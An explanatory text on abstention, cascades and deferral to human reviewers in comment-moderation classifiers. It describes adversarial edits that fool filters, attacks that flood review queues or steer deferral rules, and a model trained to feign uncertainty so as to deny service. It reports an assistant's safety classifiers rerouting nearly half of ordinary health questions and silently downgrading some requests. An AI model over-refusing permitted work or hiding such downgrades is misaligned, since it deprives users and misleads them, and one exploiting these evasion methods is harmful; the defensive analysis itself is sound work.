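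Temperature scaling is a simple correction, which Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, trace to work by Guo and colleagues in 2017. A classifier computes a raw score z for each label and then converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a number T before the conversion:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If the raw scores are 4 for abusive and 1 for acceptable, the probability of abuse is 95% at T = 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, and 82% at T = 2. Developers choose the T that makes the correct labels of a held-out set most probable.

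Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same positive number, which never changes which label comes first. With two labels, it doesn't change the order of the comments by confidence either, though with three or more it can. Temperature scaling can improve the probabilities used in Chow's rule, but in a two-label filter it can't rank a wrong answer below a correct one that had lower confidence before scaling.

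A single T may also fail to suit both familiar and unfamiliar text. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested a BERT model that answers a question by picking a phrase from a passage. When its top probability was 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on questions from the same source as its training data and about 45% of the time on questions from elsewhere. Lowering T would raise the model's confidence, correcting its underconfidence on familiar questions but worsening its overconfidence on the others. The model was underconfident on familiar questions because the test accepted several answers where the training data had given only one. When Kamath and colleagues allowed for this, the model was well calibrated on familiar questions but still overconfident on the others.

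Top probability identifies borderline comments well but misses confident mistakes, such as when the classifier assigned a 99% probability that a text about a "flim" described a company.

### Disagreement and distance

Several models trained separately may give different labels to an unusual comment even if each assigns its label a high probability. Running many models takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use test-time dropout, which runs a single model many times and randomly switches off parts of it on each run. They then measure confidence by the average of the resulting probabilities or by how much the probabilities vary. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) instead compares versions of a model saved at different points in its training, which avoids training several models.

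Disagreement can't expose a mistake that all the versions share, such as treating any mention of a religion as a sign of abuse.

Distance from the training data is a more direct sign of distribution shift. A network represents each text as a list of numbers, and software can measure how far a new list lies from the average for each label or from the nearest training texts. A comment about a new topic or in new slang may lie far from both, but measuring distance won't reveal an ordinary error on a familiar kind of comment.

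Distance also raises many false alarms, because models often handle unfamiliar text correctly. Kamath and colleagues' model answered between 40% and 48% of questions correctly on four unfamiliar datasets, and 18% on a fifth. A system that abstained on everything unfamiliar would withhold all those correct answers.

### Detectors of altered text

A detector can look for signs that someone has edited a text to fool the classifier. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) built *TCAB*, a benchmark for training and testing such detectors. They ran twelve attack methods on BERT, RoBERTa and a similar model called XLNet, using three sentiment datasets and three abuse-detection datasets, and kept the 1.5 million altered texts that changed a prediction. In the abuse-detection datasets, they attacked only the abusive comments.

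Their best detectors combined a BERT model with other evidence, such as unusual characters, awkward wording and the internal activity of the attacked classifier. For attacks on RoBERTa, detection accuracy ranged from 90.5% to 97.3% across the six datasets, with altered and unaltered texts given equal weight. The detectors could also identify the method of attack 57% to 80% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Knowing the method could help a platform link accounts that belong to the same campaign.

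The detector's 90.5% accuracy was for comments from news sites, the closest match to the invented comment site. Suppose 900 of the site's 100,000 daily comments are altered and the detector errs equally often on altered and unaltered comments. It would catch about 815 altered comments and wrongly flag about 9,400 others, so about 8% of its warnings would be correct.

These detectors also had the advantage of training on the same attack methods used to test them. The detector that Gupta and colleagues trained on TextFooler missed many valid examples from other attacks.

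The classifier may also be right about a text that has been edited. Asthana and colleagues had five people judge each of 5,581 altered texts. About 81% of the abusive comments were still abusive, but only 48% to 52% of the sentiment texts had kept their original label. For many of the sentiment texts that had not, the classifier's new prediction may have been right. A warning from such a detector justifies reviewing a comment but is a poor reason to remove it.

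### Coverage and selective risk

To compare these signals, researchers measure what happens as the system becomes stricter. Coverage is the share of inputs on which it uses the model's prediction, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs:

coverage = covered inputs / all inputs

selective risk = errors on covered inputs / covered inputs

The table lists ten invented predictions in order of confidence. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the system uses that prediction and all those above it.

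| Confidence | Correct? | Coverage (%) | Selective risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 10 | 0 |
| 0.97 | yes | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | no | 30 | 33 |
| 0.92 | yes | 40 | 25 |
| 0.88 | yes | 50 | 20 |
| 0.81 | yes | 60 | 17 |
| 0.74 | yes | 70 | 14 |
| 0.66 | no | 80 | 25 |
| 0.58 | yes | 90 | 22 |
| 0.53 | no | 100 | 30 |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve. A stricter threshold usually lowers the risk, but raising the threshold from 0.74 to 0.95 increases the risk from 14% to 33%, because the confident mistake then makes up a third of the covered predictions.

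*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. A team can cap the risk and look for the highest coverage, or fix a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk. With risk capped at 15%, the system would cover seven of the ten predictions. If moderators had time to review only two, it would have to cover eight and accept a risk of 25%.

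The average of the last column, 18.7%, summarises the curve and approximates the area under it. A perfect signal would rank the three mistakes last and average 6.5%, while a random order would average 30%. Heng and Soh also report a version that adjusts for the model's overall accuracy, which here is (18.7 − 6.5) / (30 − 6.5), or about 0.52. On this scale, 0 is a perfect order and 1 is no better than chance.

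### A threshold with a guarantee

A low selective risk on a small test set may be luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv describe a procedure that accounts for this, in which the developer chooses a target error rate and δ, the acceptable probability that the true error rate exceeds the target.

1. Collect m labelled examples that the model didn't train on and sort them by confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle. Count the covered examples, n, and the errors among them, k.
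3. Find the error rate b that solves

   Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ (n choose j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉

4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to cover more inputs. Otherwise, raise it. Repeat from step 2, halving the range each time.

The left side of the equation is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. If the true rate were higher than b, so few errors would be even less likely. The search tries about log₂ m thresholds, and dividing δ by that number accounts for the added chance that one of them shows few errors by luck.

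With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉. For 1,000 labelled examples and δ = 5%, the right side is 0.05/10 = 0.005. If the system answers 500 of them without a mistake, b = 1 − 0.005^(1/500), or 1.05%, so 500 correct answers are not quite enough to guarantee an error rate of 1%. The two most confident predictions in the table, both correct, would guarantee only an error rate below 89%.

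Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on photographs. One model, which sorted photographs into ten classes, had an error rate of about 6.5% at full coverage. With a target error rate of 2% and δ = 0.1%, it covered 84.7% of the test photographs and got 1.5% of those wrong.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples and the inputs received after release are independent draws from the same distribution. Distribution shift and deliberate evasion both break this assumption, and the procedure does not detect when this happens.

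Another problem for a comment filter is that abuse is rare. A program that flags nothing is wrong only on the 2% of comments that are abusive, so it could meet a 3% error target at full coverage. The site could instead run the procedure only on comments that the filter labels acceptable, with a target of perhaps 0.5%. The invented filter is wrong on about 0.2% of those comments.

### Tests on unfamiliar and difficult text

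Kamath and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails. They trained their question-answering model on questions about Wikipedia passages. Half of the test questions came from the same dataset and half came from one of five other datasets, such as one with questions about news articles.

They also trained a calibrator, a small second model that predicts whether the first model's answer is right. It used the first model's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Its training data included 1,600 familiar questions and 1,600 from an unfamiliar dataset that was not in the test. The table shows the percentage of questions each method could answer while keeping accuracy on those questions at 80% or 90%.

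| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| Calibrator, familiar questions only | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Calibrator, familiar and unfamiliar questions | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| Average of 30 dropout runs | 57.5 | 29.6 |
| Calibrator with dropout | 60.0 | 35.0 |
| Perfect order | 74.9 | 66.6 |

Training the calibrator on unfamiliar questions helped even though the test questions came from a different source. The calibrator needs only the model's outputs and runs quickly, whereas dropout multiplies the computing time by 30. Using the variation between dropout runs instead of their average did much worse, with 24.5% coverage at 80% accuracy. All the methods fell well short of a perfect ranking, especially at 90% accuracy.

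*Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) reported a broader and less encouraging comparison. It tested top probability against dropout, several calibrators and a training method that discourages overconfidence, using BERT and 17 datasets for question answering, duplicate detection and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Most methods beat top probability slightly on familiar data, but the improvement was negligible on shifted data, and every method did worse than top probability on adversarial data. Dropout was worse by about 1.8 points of area under the curve on duplicate questions, which Varshney and colleagues attribute to the poor accuracy of the individual runs.

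These results conflict less with those of Kamath and colleagues than they seem to. Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators only on familiar data and measured the curve separately for each dataset. Kamath and colleagues found that their calibrator's advantage almost disappeared when the test questions were all familiar or all unfamiliar. Top probability does badly on a mixture because the same score, such as 0.6, is not equally reliable on familiar and unfamiliar text. A deployed filter usually receives a mixture, so a calibrator is worth trying, but a team should test it on difficult text before relying on it.

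The adversarial data in this comparison came from fixed test sets rather than attacks on these models, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against a determined attacker.

### Can a better signal close the gap?

Rabanser divides the gap between a real signal and a perfect order into five sources, including ambiguous inputs, the model's limits and ranking errors. Calibration alone can't correct the ranking errors. In the table of ten predictions, a team could lower all the confidences until they matched the model's accuracy on average, but the mistake in third place would stay there.

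Heng and Soh started from a theorem in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to work out what the ideal signal would measure. It is a likelihood ratio:

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

Here p_c(x) measures how common inputs like x are among those the model gets right, and p_w(x) does the same for those it gets wrong. Of all the rules that withhold a given share of correct predictions, a threshold on this ratio lets through the fewest mistakes. Nobody knows the true ratio, so Heng and Soh estimated it from how close a new input is to training examples the model classified correctly and to those it got wrong.

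Suppose a comment's distance is 0.4 to nearby examples the model classified correctly and 0.8 to nearby examples it misclassified. One score is the logarithm of 0.8/0.4, or about 0.69, which favours using the prediction. An ordinary distance measure does not account for whether the model classified the nearby examples correctly.

Heng and Soh tested the signals on Amazon reviews. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve in percent, so lower is better.

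| Signal | Familiar reviews | Test with shift |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 12.2 | 13.9 |
| Distance to nearest training texts | 19.4 | 21.3 |
| Distance to correct examples compared with distance to mistakes | 12.4 | 14.2 |
| Best combination of the new signals with top probability | 11.9 | 13.6 |

Separating correct examples from mistakes made distance far more useful, but only the combinations beat top probability, the best by just 0.3 points. On images, one combination reduced the average from 8.4 to 5.0. For text, top probability is still hard to beat, as it was for Varshney and colleagues.

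### Attackers who take abstention into account

An attack can raise a classifier's confidence as well as change its label. In an example from Asthana and colleagues, a classifier labelled "the acting is amateurish" negative with 63.7% confidence. After an attack changed "amateurish" to "aateurish", the classifier labelled the sentence positive with 91.2% confidence. A system that abstained below 70% confidence would have withheld the correct prediction and used the wrong one.

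Most of the attacks described earlier stop as soon as the label changes. That can leave the altered text near the boundary between labels, where a confidence threshold catches it, so abstention may look more effective against these attacks than it is. An abuser on the comment site needs a score below 0.1 to get a comment published without review. The dots that Hosseini and colleagues inserted lowered Perspective's score to 11%. If the site treated that score as a probability, the comment would fall just inside the review band, but one more successful edit could get it published. As with a detector, testers should therefore keep searching until they find a text that gets past both the classifier and the abstention rule.

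Other attackers may want the system to abstain. Raising a harmless comment's score from 0.02 to 0.15 would send it to a moderator even though the model still labels it acceptable. Under the earlier assumptions, 5,000 such comments would use up 2,500 units of review and delay the comments that need attention. Ordinary attack success rates don't count these comments, because the predicted label never changes.

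Rabanser studied a related abuse, in which someone dishonest trains the model to be artificially unsure about chosen inputs. The model's owner can then refuse service to some people and blame uncertainty, while overall accuracy stays high. One sign is that the model's accuracy on those inputs is far higher than its confidence. Rabanser's defence checks for this and uses cryptographic proofs to verify the model's outputs. A comment site that trains its own filter needs this protection less than one that buys a filter.

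### What theory allows

Some theorists have studied what abstention can achieve when an attacker may submit any input. In an imaginary filter, every comment has a position x between 0 and 1 and is abusive if x is above an unknown cut-off. The highest acceptable training example is at 0.4 and the lowest abusive one is at 0.6. A system that abstains between those values and predicts elsewhere can't make a mistake, whatever the attacker sends. With enough training examples, few ordinary comments will fall in the gap.

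In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues studied this problem for much richer sets of rules. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes their setup. The system receives clean labelled examples and a batch of unlabelled inputs, some of which an attacker may have added or changed. It aims to make few mistakes on the batch while rarely abstaining on clean inputs. But the system gets the whole batch before it answers, whereas a comment filter must usually decide on each comment as it arrives.

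Later work covers inputs that arrive one at a time. In each of T rounds, the system receives either a clean input or one chosen by an attacker, without being told which. It predicts or abstains, then receives the correct label. Every mistake counts against it, but abstentions count only on clean inputs. The results depend on the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that the permitted rules can label in every possible combination. For the cut-off rule, d is 1.

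If the system knows the distribution of clean inputs, Blanchard and colleagues prove that for any β > 0 it can achieve

mistakes ≤ d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

expected clean abstentions ≤ 2T/β

The method tracks a number that measures the remaining uncertainty about the correct rule. This number starts below (1 + β)ᵈ and never falls below 1. The system predicts only when a mistake would shrink the number to at most three quarters of its value. After M mistakes, (3/4)ᴹ(1 + β)ᵈ must therefore still be at least 1, and solving for M gives the bound on mistakes. For 100,000 comments, with d = 10 and β = 100,000, the bounds are about 400 mistakes and two abstentions on clean comments.

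Without knowledge of the clean distribution, the guarantees are much weaker. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every set of rules with a finite d, with mistakes and clean abstentions both growing roughly as T^(3/4). *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proved that even for d = 1, some cases force their total to grow at least as fast as √T. Blanchard and colleagues then closed most of the gap. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, their method makes on the order of T^α mistakes and d · T^(1−α) clean abstentions, and they prove that no method can do better in general.

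For 100,000 comments, with d = 1 and constants ignored, the system could make about 316 mistakes and 316 clean abstentions. Reducing the mistakes to about 18 would raise the clean abstentions to about 5,600. These results assume that the attacker chooses every input in advance. For an attacker who reacts to the system's decisions, Blanchard and colleagues have guarantees only for certain sets of rules, such as linear classifiers. Those bounds include the fifth power of log T, which is about 200,000 for 100,000 comments.

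Yu and Blanchard mention content moderation as a possible use, but a deployed filter differs greatly from these models. A neural network with millions of weights can have a VC dimension d in the millions. When d is one million, the bound rises from 400 mistakes to 40 million, which is no useful limit for a day with 100,000 comments. The theory also assumes that one fixed rule gives every comment its correct label, whereas moderators disagree and guidelines change.

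The feedback also differs. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that predicts which branch a program will take and soon receives the correct answer. They also cover a version in which the system receives the label only when it predicts. The comment site is closer to the reverse, because moderators label the comments the system withholds and may never look at the ones it publishes.

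Every withheld comment takes a moderator's time, even if an attacker wrote it. The assumption that abstaining on an attacker's input costs nothing is therefore wrong, and it is the assumption that matters most for a site's budget.

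## Where withheld inputs go

When the filter withholds its prediction for a comment, the site still has to handle it. It can run a larger or different model, apply a keyword rule, ask a person, or take a cautious action such as adding a warning label or delaying the comment. The table compares these options.

| Destination | Speed | Cost | Typical errors | Same weaknesses as the first model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
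| Larger model | A fraction of a second | Often several times that of the first model | Confident mistakes on ambiguous or disguised text | Often |
| Keyword rule | Almost instant | Almost nothing | Ignores context, misses new wording | Some |
| Human reviewer | About a minute, plus the wait | Highest | Haste, fatigue, agreeing with the model | Few, unless the reviewer relies on the model |
| Warning label or delay | Instant | No labour, but a small harm to every acceptable comment | Treats abusive and acceptable comments alike | None, since it makes no prediction |

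### Cascades

A cascade is a series of models, usually ordered from the one that needs the least compute to the one that needs the most. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard version, which has three steps when there are two models.

1. The small model scores the comment.
2. If its top probability is above a threshold, the system uses its label and stops.
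3. Otherwise, the large model scores the comment and the system uses that label instead.

The small model runs on every comment, but the large one runs only on those passed on. If c₁ and c₂ are their costs per comment and s is the share passed on, then

expected cost per comment = c₁ + s · c₂

Sending everything straight to the large model costs c₂, so the cascade saves money only if s is below 1 − c₁/c₂.

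*UCCI* (2026) reports times for two models that identified camera settings in search queries. The small model took 47 milliseconds per query and the large one took 142, so if c₁ is 1, c₂ is about 3.02. A cascade that sent 30% of queries on to the large model would average 1 + 0.3 × 3.02 = 1.91 per query, or 63% of the time the large model takes alone. If it sent on more than 67%, it would save no time. A query that needs both models takes about 190 milliseconds, compared with 142 if it goes straight to the large model.

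Savings from cascades vary widely, and some cascades lose money. One cascade in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) sorted users' requests by intent. It passed 30% of them to Gemma-4-31B and matched that model's 94.2% accuracy at 37% of its cost. On a different set of decisions, the same first model was right only 59.7% of the time, so the cascade passed on 94% of the inputs and saved only 3%. A cascade that started with Kev-9B passed on 56% and cost 8% more than the second model alone, with no gain in accuracy. By the formula above, Kev-9B must have cost roughly half as much per input as the second model, which is too much for a first stage.

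*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) sets out two conditions for a cascade to improve accuracy in marking students' work. The small model must do worse on the cases it passes on than on those it keeps, and the large model must do better than the small one on the cases passed on. Both conditions held for all three model families in the study.

On the comment site, the filter makes 1,180 mistakes a day. Suppose 700 of these are in the 5,000 comments with the lowest confidence, and a larger model makes 300 mistakes on the same comments. Passing those comments to the larger model reduces the daily total to 480 + 300 = 780. Even a perfect larger model would leave 480 mistakes, because they are in comments the filter doesn't pass on.

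Passing on more comments lowers that number only if the larger model classifies them correctly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had Jev, the decision model that Lan and colleagues attacked, judge texts against a rubric and pass uncertain cases to a fallback model. The fallback repeated between 80.5% and 92.8% of the mistakes Jev made with the highest confidence, depending on the test. Passing on more cases can even reduce accuracy. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) used cascades to detect several kinds of false statement by language models. For three kinds, accuracy was highest when the first model passed on 20–30% of the cases, but for another, passing on any cases lowered it.

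In content moderation, *GLiNER Guard* (2026) combined a model of 147 million parameters with one of 8 billion. With the threshold at 0.95, the small model passed 43% of users' prompts to the large one, and the cascade's F1 for unsafe prompts was 77.4. Raising the threshold to 0.99 increased F1 to 81.1, but the large model then had to process 62% of the prompts.

Whether a cascade is worth using depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose the large model costs a tenth of a cent per comment and the small one a hundredth of a cent. At 100,000 comments a day, the large model alone costs $100 a day, and a cascade that passes 5% of them to the large model costs $15. If the cascade makes 100 more mistakes a day than the large model would, the $85 saved is worth it only if a mistake costs less than 85 cents. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a large language model generally did better alone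 than in a cascade once a mistake cost more than 10 cents, ignoring delays.

### When confidence is a poor guide

A confidence threshold uses only the small model's output, but the benefit of passing a comment on also depends on the large model. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the best rule is to pass an input on when

P(large model is right) − P(small model is right) > c

where c is the cost of running the large model, expressed in the same units as a mistake. If the large model were always right, this would be Chow's rule. The table applies it to four invented comments with c = 0.05 and compares it with a confidence threshold of 0.7.

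| Comment | Small model right | Large model right | Best choice | Threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised insult | 0.60 | 0.95 | pass on | pass on |
| Sarcasm that divides moderators | 0.60 | 0.62 | keep | pass on |
| Slang that only the small model has seen | 0.60 | 0.40 | keep | pass on |
| Politely worded threat | 0.85 | 0.99 | pass on | keep |

The threshold makes the best choice for only one of the four. It would do much better if the large model were equally accurate on all of them. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) shows that a threshold is close to the best possible rule if the small model is well calibrated and the large model's error rate doesn't vary with the small model's confidence. The threshold should then be one minus the large model's error rate, minus its running cost. If the error rate is 6% and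 the cost is equivalent to 1%, the threshold should be 0.93.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which this condition fails, all with image classifiers:

- **A specialist as the large model.** They trained the second network on every available dog photograph but only a few percent of the others. A confidence threshold sent it many photographs of other things, on which it did badly.
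- **Unreliable labels.** They gave the training images in up to 25 of 100 classes random labels. Neither network could do better than chance on those classes, so running the larger one was a waste.
- **Distribution shift.** Some classes had 500 training images and the rest only 50, but all were equally common in the test. The larger network coped better with the rare classes, and a threshold on the smaller network's confidence didn't take account of this.

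They then trained a small third network to predict, from the first network's probabilities alone, whether passing an image on would help. This third network improved accuracy in all three situations but made little difference when the other two were ordinary generalists. It could also overfit, working on its training data but not on new images. For the comment site, the case of unreliable labels is probably the most relevant, because moderators may disagree about a sarcastic comment, leaving no agreed label for a larger model to predict.

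Another approach is to train the small model further so that its confidence better indicates when to pass an input on. *Gatekeeper* (2025) describes a way to do this. The small model partly unlearns how to handle difficult inputs, so it may perform worse if it later has to work alone.

*Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) tested such cascades on corrupted images and found two failures. On images from ten classes, the large model stayed accurate, but the small one became worse at passing on the images it got wrong. On severely noisy images from 100 classes, both models were right less than 10% of the time. Better hand-over rules could help only in the first case. A team whose cascade becomes less accurate should therefore run the large model on a sample of the comments the small model kept, to find out which problem it has.

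### Keyword rules and simpler classifiers

A keyword rule is fast and takes little compute, and staff can read and correct it in minutes. But it is a weak general fallback, because the comments that a classifier withholds are often those in which no single word determines the label. The messages written to fool Dinan and colleagues' models rarely contained profanity, so a list of swear words would have missed nearly all of them. It would also flag people who quote an insult to object to it.

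Rules are more useful for a specific fault that testing has revealed. A rule might remove punctuation from inside words and flag the comment if the result is on a list of insults. That would catch "st.upid" every time, even when the neural network was confident that the comment was harmless. But to catch such confident mistakes, the site has to run the rule on every comment, not just the withheld ones.

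A simpler classifier, such as one that counts tokens, falls between a rule and a large model. It won't make all the same mistakes as a neural network, but if it learned from the same labelled comments, it may also treat any mention of a religion as a sign of abuse.

### Human reviewers

Human reviewers understand context better than the other destinations do, and dots inside words rarely fool them. They are also slow and expensive. A reviewer who handles 500 comments in an eight-hour day has about 58 seconds for each. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, each comment costs about 32 cents, hundreds of times the large model's assumed price per comment.

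Reviewers also make mistakes. The example of Chow's rule assumed that they don't, and it sent comments with a probability of abuse p between 0.1 and 0.5 to review. If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, the expected cost of a review rises from 0.5 to

0.5 + 0.1 × (5p + 1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.4p

Review then has the lowest expected loss only for p between about 0.13 and 0.29. A fairly small error rate shrinks the review band by more than half.

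Reviewers who trust the filter too much repeat some of its mistakes. Suppose the filter labels 70% of withheld comments correctly, and a reviewer working alone gets 10% wrong. If the reviewer sees the filter's labels and accepts a third of them without thinking, the reviewer's error rate rises to 1/3 × 30% + 2/3 × 10%, or about 17%. The site can avoid this by hiding the label until the reviewer has decided.

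Fatigue is harder to prevent, but the site can measure it by mixing in comments with known labels and comparing accuracy at the beginning and end of a shift. If accuracy falls, shorter shifts or a lower daily quota may be worth the loss of capacity.

### Learning to defer

Some comments are hard for the filter but easy for a reviewer, while others are hard for both. Learning to defer trains the rule for passing comments to a reviewer to account for this difference. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras et al., 2017) introduced the method and compared it with ordinary abstention, which ignores how well the decision-maker handles deferred cases. Models that learned to defer were more accurate at each rate of deferral. The best of them also did better than either the decision-maker or an ordinary classifier alone.

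The method adds one more label to the classifier's usual set, meaning "pass this to the reviewer". *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives the cost of choosing that label as

α · (1 if the reviewer is wrong, otherwise 0) + β

where α is the price of a reviewer's mistake and β is the price of asking. Take α = 1 and β = 0.05, and suppose that the filter is wrong on 20% of both veiled insults and reclaimed slurs. A reviewer who is wrong on 3% of the insults and 30% of the slurs gives these expected costs:

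| | Use the filter's label | Ask the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Veiled insults | 0.20 | 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 0.20 | 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 |

The trained rule should therefore send the insults to this reviewer and keep the slurs. A confidence threshold would treat the two groups alike.

A count of mistakes has no useful gradient, so training needs a smooth substitute. Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), found a consistent one, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it also minimises the count of mistakes. Their method needs only a sample of the expert's past decisions.

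Collecting that sample is the hard part for a comment site. Reviewers normally see only the comments that the filter withholds, so their record is little evidence of how they would handle the rest. Reviewers also leave, and a rule trained on one person's strengths may not suit a replacement.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) studies the related problem of when a language model that moderates content should escalate a case to a person. Its trained predictors gave a better combination of accuracy and cost than any standard uncertainty measure it tested. They also distinguish missing evidence, such as an incomplete transcript, from gaps in the moderation guidelines. This is useful because a reviewer can look for missing context, but only the people who write the guidelines can fill gaps in them.

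### Attacks on the hand-over

A trained hand-over rule is another model that attackers can fool. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks on systems that choose among a main model and several experts. In the untargeted attack, a small change to the input makes the rule choose a decision-maker other than the best one. In the targeted attack, the change steers the input to a particular expert, perhaps to overload that expert, or to earn money if the expert is a business partner who charges per case. Neither attack needs to change any decision-maker's answer to a given input.

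Montreuil and colleagues also propose a defence called SARD, which trains the rule against the worst small change to each input, and report that it withstood their attacks well. Both the attacks and the defence rely on slight numerical changes, which text doesn't allow, so their results show that the weakness exists but not how easily a commenter could exploit it.

### When the review queue is full

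Suppose the comment site withholds 5% of its 100,000 daily comments and has ten reviewers who each handle 500 a day. The reviewers can just keep up with the 5,000 withheld comments. If an attack raises the withheld share to 15%, the reviewers receive 15,000 comments a day and the backlog grows by 10,000 a day.

After three days, the backlog is 30,000 comments, or six days' work. It doesn't shrink when the attack ends, because the ordinary 5,000 comments a day still take up all the reviewers' time. Twelve reviewers would end the same attack with a backlog of 27,000, which their spare capacity of 1,000 a day would clear in 27 days. A site that staffs its queue for an average day therefore can't clear the backlog from a busy one, even if nobody attacks it.

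Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, point out that standard learning to defer assumes a fixed cost for each review and an immediate answer. In their model, congestion delays reviewers' answers, and capacity varies over time. A simple way to apply this is to let the cost of review rise with the wait. If a review costs 0.5 units plus 0.1 for each day of waiting, a two-day wait raises the cost to 0.7. If reviewers are always right, Chow's rule then sends only comments with p between 0.14 and 0.30 to review. At a wait of about 3.3 days, that range disappears and the site stops adding to the queue.

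The order of the queue also matters. With the same costs as before, reviewing a comment with p = 0.17 saves about 0.33 units compared with the better of publishing and removing it. Reviewing one with p = 0.45 saves only 0.05, even though the filter is less certain of its label, because removing it automatically would cost 0.55. Reviewers should therefore start with the comments near 0.17. An attacker could try to fill that part of the queue, so the site should also limit how many queued comments can come from a single account.

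A site needs a default for comments that reviewers can't get to, and attackers may learn what it is. They can then flood the review queue to get abuse published if the default is to publish, or to silence other people if the default is to remove.

A warning label is a compromise between publishing a comment and removing it. Suppose that hiding a comment behind a warning reduces the harm of an abusive comment from 5 units to 3 and does 0.2 units of harm if the comment is acceptable. If p is the probability that the comment is abusive, the expected harm is 3p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 2.8p. Without reviewers, the site should publish comments with p below about 0.09, label those between 0.09 and 0.21, and remove the rest. The benefit depends on whether readers heed the warning, so the site would have to measure the harm of a labeled abusive comment instead of assuming it is 3 units.

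Delayed posting suits comments that may soon become easier to classify, for instance because the same text arrives from fifty new accounts. The delay helps only if a person or program checks the comment again.

### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube had to choose such a default for its whole platform in 2020, when it sent its reviewers home because of the pandemic. Its software normally flags videos for people to assess. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers decide each quarter that millions of the flagged videos break no rules. With fewer reviewers, YouTube could either remove only as much as the remaining staff could check or let the software remove more on its own. It let the software remove more, knowing that this would take down some acceptable videos.

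YouTube removed more than twice as many videos from April to June as in the previous quarter. International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos* gives the total as about 11.4 million. Removals more than tripled for violent extremism and child safety, where the company deliberately accepted lower accuracy. The table combines YouTube's percentages with the counts in TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

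| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 40,000 | 161,000 |

The true error rate for removals was probably between about 1.4% and 50%. The 161,000 reinstated videos were about 1.4% of all removals, which is likely to be an underestimate because some people with a good case never appeal. The 50% of appealed removals that were reversed is probably an overestimate, because people appealed less than 3% of removals and those with a good case were probably more likely to appeal. The rise from 25% to 50% is still good evidence that removals became less accurate, especially as the number of appeals also doubled.

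To limit the harm of its mistakes, YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes (penalties that count against a channel) for videos that no person had reviewed, and it assigned extra staff to appeals. Other sites could easily copy these measures. For example, a site that removes comments automatically could have a person review a comment before banning its writer. YouGov, citing the *Financial Times*, later reported that YouTube was bringing its human moderators back.

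### Rerouting to a less capable model

A cascade passes difficult inputs to a stronger model, but some developers of AI assistants now pass requests that a classifier flags as dangerous to a weaker one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a large language model released in June, describes classifiers for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. If one of them flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The API blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason, but programmers can opt in to the fallback.

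A false alarm harms the user less if the input is rerouted rather than refused, because the user still gets an answer, so a developer can set the classifier to flag more inputs. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch so that it could release the model weeks or months earlier.

The classifier raised many false alarms. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 ordinary health questions in the first days after the launch, and the system rerouted 243 of them (48.6%). It rerouted 88.9% of questions about cancer, 95% of questions containing "survive", and no questions about treatment. Like Perspective with mentions of religion, the classifier appears to have reacted more to vocabulary than to intent. In August, Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that reduced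 biology-related rerouting by about 85% in the company's own tests.

Users objected more strongly when they couldn't tell that rerouting had happened. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash after readers of the system card found that Fable 5 would silently downgrade some requests about advanced AI development. Anthropic replaced this with a visible fallback within days. Silent rerouting also makes testing harder, because an outside researcher may attribute the weaker model's answers to the stronger one.

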